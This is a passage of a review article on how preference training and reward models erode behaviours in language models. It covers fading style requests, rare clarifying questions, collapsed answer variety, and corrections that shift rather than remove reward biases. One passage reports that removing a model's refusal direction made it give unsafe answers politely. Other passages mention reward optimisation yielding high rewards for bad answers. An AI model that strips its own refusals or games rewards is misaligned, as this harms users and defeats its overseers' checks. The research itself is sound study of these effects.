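Here w is about 0.52, so the average difference of 5.8 points corresponds to a gap of about 12 points between opposing rules and the rest. Rules that oppose a default may also be harder for unrelated reasons, and a judge model contributed to 87 per cent of the verdicts. Still, every model did worse on the opposing rules. In both studies, models followed most instructions that opposed their defaults but failed on them more often than on other instructions.

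### Requests that fade during a conversation

A user who asks for a certain style usually expects it to last beyond the next reply. *Style Amnesia* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, 2025) tested whether five models that converse by voice would keep to one speaking style throughout a conversation when asked to. The ten styles included a sad tone, an Indian English accent and fast speech. A simulated user talked with each model about 100 everyday topics without repeating the request. Automatic judges checked the model's first four replies in each conversation.

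If F₁ is the percentage of first replies in the requested style and F₂ to F₄ are the percentages for the next three, the measure of fading is

D = [max(F₁ − F₂, 0) + max(F₁ − F₃, 0) + max(F₁ − F₄, 0)] / 3

For a sad tone, D was 65 points for GPT-4o mini, 27 for GPT-4o and 21 for Gemini Live. Because the formula counts every fall but treats a rise as zero, chance can produce a D of a point or two. These values are far larger than that, although the judge's emotion ratings matched those of human listeners only moderately well.

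Happy and neutral tones and a North American accent faded least. Most of the models also used them when the researchers asked only for a certain speed or volume, so these styles appear to be the defaults. A default style can hardly fade, because a model that stopped following the request would still speak the same way. The result is still consistent with models returning to their defaults after an instruction has moved them away.

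The commercial models could still identify the requested style. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini which tone to use, it correctly named the sad tone every time. Asking this question before each reply reduced its D for sadness from 65 to 30 points, and for an Indian accent from 50 to 15. Step-Audio 2 mini, an open model that often named the wrong style, improved little. Putting the request in the system prompt instead of the user's message made most models less likely to follow it, even in their first reply.

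Lin and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier part of the conversation as it writes. In Step-Audio 2 mini, the words of the style request received more than 8 per cent of the attention during the first reply and less than 0.6 per cent during the fourth. But the share for any fixed piece of text tends to shrink as a conversation grows, so this doesn't prove that the lower attention caused the fading. A system whose speech generator received the request again at every turn lost no more than 3 points on emotional tone, which suggests that repeating the request helps.

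A model's earlier answers can also influence its later ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code to group data with a method called UMAP, then later asked to use t-SNE instead. The model kept a setting that suited only UMAP, which caused a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier answer, the model wrote correct code. They found that habits of style can spread from one answer to the next in the same way.

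They also tested this on real conversations with four models, including GPT-5.2. Replacing each earlier answer with a one-sentence summary made answers about 25 per cent shorter, and a judge model often rated the next answer as good as or better than the original. When the models saw the full text, they tended to repeat the earlier answers. In the main tests, however, those answers came from the original conversations, so other models had written many of them. The effect is therefore better described as anchoring on earlier assistant answers than on a model's own words.

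Anchoring should preserve a requested style as well as a default one. If the first few replies are in the right style, they give the model examples to copy. The spoken models drifted back anyway, so their own obedient replies evidently didn't hold them in place. Anchoring might still make a lapse last once it has happened. Let a be the chance that a reply in the requested style follows another such reply, and b the chance that one follows a lapse. The share of replies in the requested style then changes from turn to turn as

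f(t+1) = a · f(t) + b · [1 − f(t)]

If a model keeps to a requested style 80 per cent of the time when its previous reply did, and 10 per cent of the time when it didn't, a style present in every first reply appears in 80 per cent of second replies, 66 per cent of third ones and 56 per cent of fourth ones. The same decline could occur if the request lost force equally in all conversations, whatever the style of the previous reply. Averages for each turn can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers could test them by replacing a lapsed reply with one in the requested style and checking whether the next reply is more likely to follow it.

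## Behaviours that fade although nobody forbids them

A user who asks for a sad tone can notice if it fades. Many useful behaviours have no such check, because the situation calls for them but no instruction mentions them. Someone who asks how to get a stain out of wool rarely tells the model to ask what the stain is, or to stop after one sentence if that is enough. A model that replies with its usual numbered steps hasn't disobeyed any instruction, and the steps are probably sensible.

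The loss is visible only in how often the behaviour occurs over many conversations. In the earlier example, preference training cut the question about the stain from 2 per cent of answers to 0.04 per cent. Few users would notice, because even a model that still asked the question 2 per cent of the time would have about an even chance of giving 34 answers in a row without asking it. A user would have to see about 150 such answers in a row before the original rate began to look implausible (0.98¹⁵⁰ is about 5 per cent).

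*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), a collection of case reports on AI behaviour, describes an agent (a model that carries out tasks with some independence) that received 312 instructions over 30 days. It rated 76 as ambiguous, asked no clarifying questions about them, and interpreted 54 per cent of them correctly. Jeong points out that a model that never asks looks fully competent in any single exchange. The figures come from the agent's own account, which Jeong places at the lowest of four levels of evidence, so they only illustrate the problem.

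### Why clarifying questions lose comparisons

In ordinary preference data, annotators judge only the next reply, so they have little chance to see whether a clarifying question was useful. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) argue in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this favours complete answers that presume too much. In their example, a user asks about football, which means different sports to different people, and GPT-4 and Gemini each assume one of them. An annotator who has the assumed sport in mind sees a complete answer beside a clarifying question, but not what the question would have led to.

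*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) reports such a bias in UltraFeedback, a synthetic set of comparisons. Questions of any kind appeared in 13.8 per cent of the preferred answers and 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones. So when only one answer in a pair contained a question, that answer was preferred at most 43 per cent of the time, or at odds of 0.75. By the amplification formula, training at β = 0.1 would divide the odds of a question by about 18. The count includes rhetorical questions and closing offers of help, so the bias against clarifying questions could be larger or smaller.

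The same study was an early attempt to measure the loss in behaviour. Linguists use "grounding" to mean what speakers do to make sure they understand each other. Shaikh and colleagues counted grounding acts (clarifying questions, follow-up questions and short acknowledgements such as "I see") in conversations about emotional support, English lessons and charity appeals. For each message from the human expert, they had GPT-3.5 write an alternative based on the conversation up to that point. The model's messages were on average 77.5 per cent less likely to contain a grounding act. English teachers asked for clarification in 3.8 per cent of their messages, compared with 0.6 per cent for the model. In emotional support, the human experts did so in 3.1 per cent of their messages and the model never did.

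To find the cause, the researchers trained Mistral 7B in stages and repeated the test on saved checkpoints. Supervised fine-tuning did not clearly change how closely the model's use of these acts matched that of the human experts. The match got steadily worse during DPO, and the researchers concluded that preference training erodes grounding. In this experiment, though, DPO mainly worsened the timing of the acts. The DPO version asked for clarification in 0.9 per cent of messages and the fine-tuned version in 0.5 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. The DPO version also acknowledged the other speaker more often. The acts did become rarer in a separate group of models trained on human comparisons, by an average of 12 per cent after DPO and 7 per cent after reinforcement learning.

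### What happens in real conversations

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of people using OpenAI's models through WildChat and Bing Chat. Assistants asked for clarification in 2 per cent of their turns, and users in 6 per cent of theirs. The paper presents this as models clarifying a third as often as humans, but users and assistants have different jobs. In a third dataset, MultiWOZ, people played the assistant, and they too asked for clarification in only 2 per cent of turns. A low rate is therefore not a deficit in itself, although the equal rates don't prove that the models asked when they should have, because the conversations differ in subject.

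The users' reactions are better evidence. They corrected a misunderstanding in 18 per cent of their turns with models, but in 3 per cent with people playing the assistant. On WildChat, the chance that a user's turn was a correction or a rephrased request rose from 12 to 30 per cent if their previous turn had been one too, though difficult requests could explain this as well as poor replies could.

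Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 opening messages. Models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation behaved correctly on 96 per cent of the messages that needed no question from the model, and on 2 per cent of those that did. The 2 per cent figure probably exaggerates the failure. To decide which messages needed a question, the researchers used a program that predicted, from the opening message alone, whether the user would later run into trouble. The program scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the researchers kept only its confident and correct predictions. They classed "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing a question, though a short list of common causes is a reasonable reply.

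### Agents that guess

A wrong guess does more harm when the model acts on it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier tests in which ten models asked too few questions, a problem that worsened as conversations grew longer. Agents in these tests also tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

Post-training evidently doesn't have to stop models from asking questions, since some still ask much more often than others. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information, and gave them a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

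How often a model asks for clarification also depends on the software around it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses, which are programs that supply a model with context and tools. Each task had an unclear or missing goal, background or set of constraints. Agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of these runs in three harnesses, and in 26.6 per cent in the fourth, NullClaw. The averages differed more between harnesses than between models, so a low rate in one product is weak evidence about the model itself.

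When the goal was missing, success fell from 76.5 to 12.5 per cent. Huang and colleagues estimated that answers to the questions the agents did ask would have raised it to 36.6 per cent, assuming that each answer supplied everything that was missing. When a restriction was missing, agents completed the task in 77.5 per cent of runs, about as often as with full instructions, but every completed run broke a restriction. A completed task can therefore hide the fact that the agent needed to ask a question. The test's design partly accounts for this result, since an agent can hardly ask about a rule it has no sign of.

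Asking more often would help less if the questions didn't seek the information the model needed, and at present many don't. *From Questions to Decisions* (Koutsopoulos, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) tested four leading models on planning tasks such as assigning nurses to shifts. With facts missing, the first plan was unworkable on 58 to 98 per cent of tasks, compared with 5 to 28 per cent when the models had all the facts. By asking, the models uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32 to 41 per cent of those that made no difference. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), nine models worked in a web browser for simulated users. The models asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24 per cent of the questions concerned something the user had left out.

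### One request, two replies

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) traces an ambiguous request through to its outcome. A user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into tokens with NLTK, a language-processing library, but doesn't say which tokenizer to use or whether to clean up the text first.

An ordinary model immediately wrote a complete, commented function that also converted the text to lower case and removed punctuation and common words such as "the", which the user had not asked for. The user, played by another model, objected to these steps, but the final version was still wrong. The model trained by Wu and colleagues first asked about the tokenizer, error handling and installation. Its function passed every test, and the conversation used fewer tokens.

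A judge that rated only the helpfulness of the first reply preferred the complete function. A score for correctness gave both replies zero, since one contained wrong code and the other contained none. Wu and colleagues therefore reward a reply m by what it leads to:

MR(m) = E[R∗(conversation so far, m, later turns)]

The expectation is an average over simulated continuations of the conversation. R∗ is task success plus a judge's engagement score, minus a length penalty. When the simulations ran two or three turns ahead, this reward was clearly higher for the question.

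Whether a question is worth its cost depends on three quantities. Let q be the chance that the model's guess is right, L the time that a wrong guess wastes, and c the time it takes to read and answer the question. Asking saves time on average if

(1 − q) · L > c

Suppose a clarifying question takes the user one minute to answer, and a function written from a wrong guess takes six minutes to repair. Asking then saves time on average unless the guess has at least a five-in-six chance of being right. If the repair took only one minute, asking would never save time. An annotator who compares first replies sees the delay caused by the question but doesn't have to repair the function after a wrong guess.

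Jeong's agent estimated that rework on its 76 ambiguous instructions had taken 136 minutes of its own time and 51 minutes of its human partner's, while asking would have taken 35 minutes in total. If only the human's time matters, asking would have saved between 16 and 51 minutes in a month, a much smaller gain than when both are counted.

### Rewarding what comes later

Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler form of the same idea. In their method, simulated annotators answer the model's question and see the answer it then gives before judging. If a question and a direct answer do equally well, the direct answer wins. They trained three models to ask questions, changing only how the candidate questions were ranked, and measured F1, which combines how many of the expected answers a system finds with how many of its own answers are right. Llama 2 scored 32.8 when questions were ranked by the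 eventual answer and 28.3 when they were ranked by an ordinary single-turn reward model. The other two models gained by similar amounts. Both rankings chose only among questions, so the result shows that a single-turn reward model is bad at recognising a useful question, but not that it scores answers above questions.

Wu and colleagues also tested their model with 201 people who were writing documents. Its users were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and took 10.4 per cent less time than users of Llama 3.1 8B without the added training. Looking ahead made a difference beyond the engagement score included in the reward, since the gains were smaller in a simulated test that used the same components without look-ahead.

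Simulated users correct a model's mistakes more often than real users do. In the study by Koutsopoulos and colleagues, when a plan was wrong, real people left the correcting fact out of 43 per cent of their replies, while a simulated user left it out of 7 per cent. A wrong guess is therefore harder to recover from with real users, and a reward computed with simulated users will tend to undervalue the question that would have prevented the wrong guess.

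A question can help the user after the conversation has ended. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) examined whether agents learn lasting facts about a user, such as standing rules, before they need them. Supplying the missing rules raised accuracy on later tasks by 62 to 77 percentage points, yet eight leading agents seldom collected them, even when forced to ask something. A reward that ends with the conversation would give no credit for asking about such rules either.

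### When it is better just to answer

Needless questions annoy people, and training a model to ask produces more of them. Wu and colleagues tested their model on reading questions that people had marked as ambiguous or clear. It asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 per cent before training, but direct answers to the clear ones fell from 90 to 72 per cent. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the trained model makes the better choice more often only when at least a third of requests are ambiguous:

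18.1 / (18.1 + 36.6) ≈ 0.33

The numbers are the percentage points lost on clear questions and gained on ambiguous ones. A service that mostly receives clear requests would do better with the old default.

Prompting a model to ask questions works less well. In the study with 201 people, one version of Llama had only a prompt that encouraged questions, and a participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over." Participants also took longer with it than with the unprompted model. When Shaikh and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 such a prompt in 2023, the share of emotional support messages with follow-up questions rose from 11 to 42 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for human supporters.

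When Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its completion rate on requests in the users' own words fell only slightly, from 43.4 to 42.1 per cent. On action tasks where the original instruction was already complete, it fell from 58.3 to 47.2 per cent. Part of this drop reflects the scoring, because the simulated user answered with wishes that weren't in the original task and the automatic check didn't account for them. Missing information was not the main difficulty either, since only 17 per cent of the cases in which a model did worse on a user's own wording lost points solely on things the user had never mentioned.

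Often the best reply answers the most likely case and mentions the exception, rather than only guessing or only asking a question. For example, a model can give the usual advice for wool and add that grease needs a different treatment. The user has one more sentence to read but doesn't need another turn to get an answer.

### Short answers and stopping

A user who gets a short answer can ask for more, but a single-turn comparison ends before that can happen. The short answer therefore has to satisfy the annotator by itself, while a longer one can cover several things the annotator might want. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people usually chose the shorter version, so they don't simply like length. Short answers are at a disadvantage mainly when the extra text might be useful, or when a reward model that favours length replaces the human judge.

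In the logs from WildChat and Bing Chat, 45 per cent of the assistants' turns contained more than the user had reasonably asked for. People playing the assistant did this in 5 per cent of turns. A language model assigned these labels, and its agreement with human annotators was good but not perfect. The tasks also differed, but neither problem seems likely to explain a ninefold gap.

Extra text can save the user a turn. If 100 more words take 25 seconds to read and another exchange takes a minute, adding them saves time on average when the user would otherwise ask for them more than about 42 per cent of the time (25/60). A reward for the whole conversation can account for both reading time and extra turns. Wu and colleagues trained a model with such a reward, which included a penalty on total length. The model's output fell from about 2,490 to 2,000 tokens per conversation in document editing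 and from 3,400 to 2,370 in mathematics, while results on both tasks improved. A model can thus learn to write less without being told to, if the reward reflects how much the user has to read.

For agents, the equivalent of a short answer is stopping before the task is finished. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a simulated older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. MiniMax M3 stopped before sending it. The user gave it five out of five, but the automatic check recorded a failure because no offer had gone out. Stops that the user had asked for made up 138 of the 343 action cases in which a model scored lower than it had on the original instruction. Using such a check as a training reward would teach agents to keep going when users want them to stop.

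There is less evidence on whether agents stop unprompted when a task is no longer worth doing. Jeong's agent judged that it should have abandoned 27 per cent of its tasks, but this figure is also self-reported.

### Unusual answers

An annotator who compares two jokes about coffee sees each one once. A joke that the model tells everyone looks as fresh as one it rarely tells, so the comparison doesn't reward variety. Any bias towards familiar text also puts the rarer joke at a disadvantage.

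Minority views can become underrepresented in preference data before training starts. When several annotators judge the same pair of answers, developers often keep only the majority's choice, a practice that Zhang, Knox and Choi criticise for favouring a single accepted answer. If 30 per cent of people prefer an answer that takes a minority view, and five random annotators vote on each comparison, that answer wins only 16 per cent of the time. The reward model learns from these majority labels, and training amplifies the imbalance further.

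*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, July 2026) shows how an unrelated request can displace an unusual answer. Parikh gave 44 models 31 prompts with many acceptable answers, such as "Name a tree." In ordinary chat the models' answers were already very similar, and 94 per cent of the trees were oaks. Parikh then repeated the prompts but asked for the answers in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. The change of format gave the models no reason to choose a different tree.

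Parikh measured how unusual an answer is by its surprisal:

s = −log₂ p

Here p is roughly the share of the other models' answers, in the same format, that match a given answer. An answer that matches half of them has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one that matches a quarter has 2 bits. Average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits in chat to 1.58 in JSON, so the typical share rose from 29 to 33 per cent. The change was small on average but much larger in some cases. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", the share of answers that were "serendipity" rose from 41 to 64 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2 had given some of the most unusual answers in chat, and its surprisal fell by half.

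Parikh found 144 cases in which a model regularly gave an answer other than the most common one, and sampled each case 20 more times in chat and 20 more times in JSON. Asking for JSON significantly changed the answers in 76 of the 144 cases. When asked for a fruit, GPT-5.6 Terra named mango in all 20 chat replies and apple in all 20 JSON replies, whereas Claude Fable 5 still named mango in 19 of its 20 JSON replies.

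Parikh reports that 29 per cent of the defaults reverted outright to the most common answer, but doesn't specify whether the base is the 76 that changed or all 144. The number of reversions is therefore either 22 or 42, and only 42 would be a majority of the changes. JSON also introduced new defaults, which need not be the most common answer. Claude Fable 5, for example, always chose cerulean as its colour in JSON but never in chat.

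The models moved towards the same answers as one another, but each model repeated itself only slightly more. The ratio of different answers to samples within each model fell from 0.42 to 0.39. XML, another format that models often use to pass data to software, had nearly the same effect as JSON. Two other data formats, YAML and CSV, had no reliable effect overall, and asking for the answer in square brackets made answers slightly more varied.

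Parikh thinks this pattern suggests that tool-use training, which often requires replies in JSON or XML, is the main cause. That is plausible, but the study used only one wording for each format and could not separate the effects of post-training from those of the pretraining text. The study provides no evidence that human preferences caused the shift.

A one-word answer is also very different from an original idea or a minority opinion, and a user who wants the name of a tree loses nothing by getting "oak". The loss of variety doesn't matter when a program extracts a date from an invoice, which has only one correct answer, but it does when software collects many answers, as in a simulated survey or a tool that suggests names. Someone who had tried the model in chat would expect more variety than the software receives.

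## Ways to weaken a default, and what each shifts elsewhere

Developers have tried to restore variety and suppress unwanted habits in several ways. The easiest is to change only the prompt. Others are to edit the finished model, correct the reward or rewrite the training objective. Many of these methods work on the feature they target, but they also tend to change others unintentionally.

### Changing the prompt

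A system prompt can prohibit a habit, as OpenAI's instruction about goblins did in Codex. This takes almost no effort and usually works, as the ReFormBench results showed. But it covers only the habits it names. In the MATS study, two copies of GPT-5.2 that were told not to use frameworks or heavy formatting still drifted back to tasks and rules.

A prohibition is also little help when the problem is a lack of variety, because the user would have to list every answer the model gives too often. *Verbalized Sampling*, which attributes this problem to typicality bias, proposes asking for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most likely reply to any request, which for one joke is a stock joke. The most likely reply to a request for a set of jokes with probabilities is itself varied, and the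 paper argues that it approximates the range of jokes the model learned in pretraining.

In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request, and human ratings rose by 25.7 per cent. It recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's variety. More capable models gained more, and tests showed no loss of factual accuracy or safety. Users can increase variety further by asking only for answers with a probability below some limit.

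The probabilities in these lists are not very reliable, because the model writes them as text and they need not match the probabilities used to sample its tokens. In one example, a model asked for US states gave Alaska 17 per cent and Vermont 12 per cent. The lists can also repeat from one request to the next. If a model returned the same five jokes every time, two jokes drawn at random from many of its lists would match one time in five. Longer lists would help, but the researchers found that quality falls when the model must give too many answers at once.

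Asking for probabilities may add little to asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers a model can give, on simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities after the plain request and 87.2 per cent when the request also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4 and 93.8 per cent. The original wording from *Verbalized Sampling* did worse with both models (77.6 per cent for GPT-4o and 89.3 per cent for Llama). Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from putting many answers in one reply, where the model can make each new answer differ from the earlier ones. The test only counted short answers, so asking for probabilities might still help with stories and jokes.

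Either way, the model has to write several times as much, and the user gets a list instead of an answer or needs software to pick one item from it.

### Editing a direction in the activations

A developer who has a model's weights can change its style without using the prompt at all. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, gave a model 10,000 instructions twice, once with a system prompt that requested a style and once without. They recorded the activations both times and averaged the difference, which gave them a direction for the style. They then edited the matrices through which each layer adds to the activations:

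W′ = W ± s · r · rᵀ · W

Here W is the original matrix, r is the style direction scaled to length 1, rᵀ is r written as a row, and s is the strength of the edit. The edit multiplies the part of the layer's output that lies along r by 1 + s or 1 − s and leaves the rest unchanged. With the minus sign and s = 1, that part becomes zero.

The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over eight styles that include sad, concise, French and rap. GPT-4 judged both quality and style.

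| Method | Quality (out of 10) | Answers in the requested style |
|---|---|---|
| No style requested | 7.89 | 0% |
| System prompt | 7.62 | 99% |
| Training with DPO | 7.71 | 82% |
| Edit, strength tuned for each style | 7.13 | 95% |
| Edit, strength 1 | 5.23 | 45% |
| Tuned edit, then DPO | 7.95 | 96% |

In Xu and Sheng's figures for single styles, a system prompt produced the requested style more often than editing did and reduced quality less, although they write that editing succeeds substantially more often. Editing did better when they combined two styles, succeeding 92 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the system prompt. An edit also takes up no space in the prompt.

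The best strengths were between 1.1 and 1.4. An edit of strength 1 scored worst on both measures, even though it should have stayed closer to the original model and kept more of its quality. The paper doesn't explain why.

Most of these tests added a style, but Xu and Sheng suppressed one default, refusal, by removing its direction. The edited model refused less often and gave more unsafe answers, but an automatic rating of toxic language did not rise. As they point out, a model can explain politely how to build explosives. A developer who checked only tone would have missed the change.

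### Training pairs in which the feature loses

Developers can also teach the reward model to stop rewarding a superficial feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with counterfactual pairs. They took comparisons from the Skywork data in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. They then trained the reward model on the new pairs, with the original preferred answer still labelled as better, so it learned that adding jargon doesn't make a worse answer better. They mixed in ordinary comparisons so the training data wouldn't become too unusual.

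After this training, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 32.5 per cent of cases on average, down from 39.4 per cent. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The effect varied widely by feature. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure, and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy.

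Both increases follow from the design of the pairs. The added feature always appears in the losing answer, so the method can only lower the feature's score. That helps when a reward model overvalues the feature. But these reward models already chose lists about as often as people did, and flattery slightly less often, so lowering the scores moved them further from people's choices. Developers need to know whether a reward model overvalues or undervalues a feature before they use this method.

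Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the corrected reward models on prepared answers but did not train a language model with them. A correction that looks successful in this test can still have unwanted effects when the reward model is used for training.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, followed a correction through to the trained model. They chose one of the most familiar remedies, a penalty on length. Using reinforcement learning, they trained Llama 3.2 3B on the scores of a Skywork reward model, after changing each score to

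r(x,y) − λ · n/100

where n is the number of tokens in the answer and λ sets the size of the penalty. At λ = 8, an answer that is 100 tokens longer has to earn 8 more points to break even. They trained four models at each of three settings (λ = 0, 4 and 8).

As the penalty increased, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed the same, but on TriviaQA, where the model answers factual questions in its own words, it fell from 56 to 41 per cent. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. The chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than a wrong one fell from 72 to 65 per cent, where 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The models trained without a penalty stayed at the original level on all three measures, so reinforcement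 learning alone did not cause the damage.

Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, meaning that when developers penalise one superficial feature, training pressure shifts to another. This probably happens through hedging. Hedges use tokens, and reward models already tend to mark them down, so a length penalty adds to the pressure against them.

This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, which is the larger change. Shorter answers may be less accurate because they leave less room to recall related facts or work something out. The experiment shows that the penalty caused both changes, but not that it did so by shifting a single pressure from length to confidence.

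A simplified case shows when a penalty will affect another feature. Suppose that the features of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. At the training optimum, a penalty of λ per unit of length ℓ changes the average of any other feature f by

−λ · Cov_ref(f, ℓ) / β

Suppose confidence and length each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.3 because longer answers hedge more. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, average length falls by one standard deviation and average confidence rises by 0.3. If the correlation were +0.3, confidence would fall by 0.3 instead, and if it were zero, confidence wouldn't change.

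### Why stored answers cannot reveal the shift

The covariance in that formula is calculated over answers from the language model being trained. Developers usually test a correction on the stored answers of a benchmark such as RewardBench, where length and confidence may be related differently. A common correction estimates how much the score depends on length across a set of stored answers and subtracts that part. The correction will then pass a test for length bias on the same answers because it was fitted to them.

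Lamparth and colleagues prove that better benchmarks of this kind would not solve the problem. They construct four reference models and keep the reward model, the correction and the stored answers the same. Any score based on the stored answers is then identical in all four cases, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. But the trained models differ. The first improves without side effects, and the second improves while another superficial feature shifts. In the third, a feature shifts without any improvement, and in the fourth, the correction goes too far and lowers quality.

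Accuracy on answer pairs also doesn't measure the scale of the reward model's scores. If a correction doubles every score, the ranking of the answers stays the same, and so does the accuracy, but the effect on training is the same as halving β.

The researchers found such failures in published corrections too. One calibration method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models, measured on a set of general requests. That figure pools answers to all the requests, but training compares answers to the same request. Within single requests, the four strongest reward models ended up with a negative correlation, which in three of them was stronger than the original correlation. On school mathematics, all five models ended up favouring longer answers.

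To detect a shift, developers have to examine a language model's answers after optimisation. They can train the model once on the original reward and once on the corrected one, or use best-of-N sampling instead, which takes less compute. They then compare the two sets of answers for quality and for other features, at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating this with two reference models of different origins, and prove that these measurements are enough to tell the four outcomes apart.

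The proof assumes that the developer can measure true quality and has listed every superficial feature that matters. Neither assumption is realistic for open-ended requests. Factual accuracy can stand in for quality on trivia questions, but not on a request for advice. A feature missing from the list can shift without anyone noticing. The tests also compare averages, so they would miss a model that became overconfident on some questions and timid on others.

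None of the 30 published works on reward correction that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported all the evidence needed to show that a correction removed a bias instead of moving it. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of those only the new tests showed the drop. Another twelve measured an improvement in the trained model but didn't report what happened to its other features. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the trained model's quality. Many of the corrections may still have worked.

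Sycophancy is worth tracking, although it did not change significantly in the length experiment. The researchers also examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement in a model whose answers follow the same pattern.

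### Em dashes and "rather than"

In the prose of successive models, one habit seems to replace another. The most extensive counts come from the marketing firm Graphite. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 web articles that people wrote before the release of ChatGPT with 90,000 articles on the same topics from nine recent models. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88 per cent less often than the human writers, but used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" about 12 times as often.

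Other habits also differ between versions. Graphite found about 3,700 words and phrases that Astra overuses, slightly more than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Of all the words and phrases that either model overused, only 45 per cent were overused by both. Sol wrote "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra wrote "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Astra's overall word choice was further from human writing than GPT-4.1's. Claude Opus 5's was closer to human writing than Claude Opus 4's, although Opus 5 used the pattern "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as people do.

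Two studies give reason to read the figure of 12 with care. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which studies corrective phrases in research papers, points out that Graphite's category is broad and includes the words "does not". It also argues that a useful contrast and a gratuitous one can contain the same words. *Not X, but When* (2026), which studies the equivalent habit in Mandarin, similarly distinguishes how often models use an expression from whether it suits the context. A count includes both "Whales are mammals, not fish", which corrects a mistake that a reader might make, and "This is not a recipe but a journey", which corrects nothing.

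Any list of well-known habits is also subject to a selection effect. Graphite reports that 11 well-known signs of AI writing have weakened by 21 to 50 per cent across model families. People know these signs because older models overused them, so a new model with just as many habits, but different ones, would show few of the signs on the list.

The counts are consistent with developers penalising the em dash and models using "rather than" more as a result. They can't confirm this, because successive models also differ in their data, size and training. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, one with a penalty on em dashes and one without, and compare how often each uses other constructions.

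### Changing how strongly training sharpens a preference

Penalising features one by one leaves the amplification in place. Raising β preserves more of the reference model's variety, but weakens the useful effects of training along with the harmful ones. Lowering β, or removing the penalty it scales, can help a model solve more problems over many attempts. However, according to the review of such work in *SAGE* (2026), this often makes training unstable, with worse results on single attempts or high rewards for bad answers.

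Slocum and colleagues split the penalty in two. The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the model's answers are under the reference model, minus the entropy, which measures how varied they are. The standard objective gives both parts the weight β. Slocum and colleagues keep β for the first and give the second its own weight, γ, which changes the optimum to

π∗(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/γ) · exp(r(x,y)/γ)

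If a share p of people prefer an answer, that share now enters the formula as p^(1/γ). With β and γ both at 0.1, a 60 per cent preference between two equally likely answers becomes 98 per cent, as before. Raising γ to 0.2 reduces the 98 per cent to 88, and at γ = 1 the preference stays at 60 per cent.

When γ is larger than β, the reference model's probabilities are raised to a power below 1, which makes all rare text more common, clumsy sentences as well as original ideas. Slocum and colleagues found that quality eventually falls as γ rises, though much more slowly than when they raised the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1.4, a story about a doctor ended in fragments of computer code. Temperature acts on each token separately, so one bad token can spoil the rest of the answer, while γ acts on whole answers and keeps the best ones the most likely.

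The method helped most when a model could try a hard problem many times. On the hardest school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts, it beat ordinary DPO by 10 per cent and DPO with a higher temperature by 4 per cent. On easy and medium problems ordinary DPO did best, and the more varied models were worse at solving a problem on the first attempt.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead of the penalty, in a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). From their ratio formula, two answers are equally likely at the optimum when

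r(y₁) + β · log π_ref(y₁) = r(y₂) + β · log π_ref(y₂)

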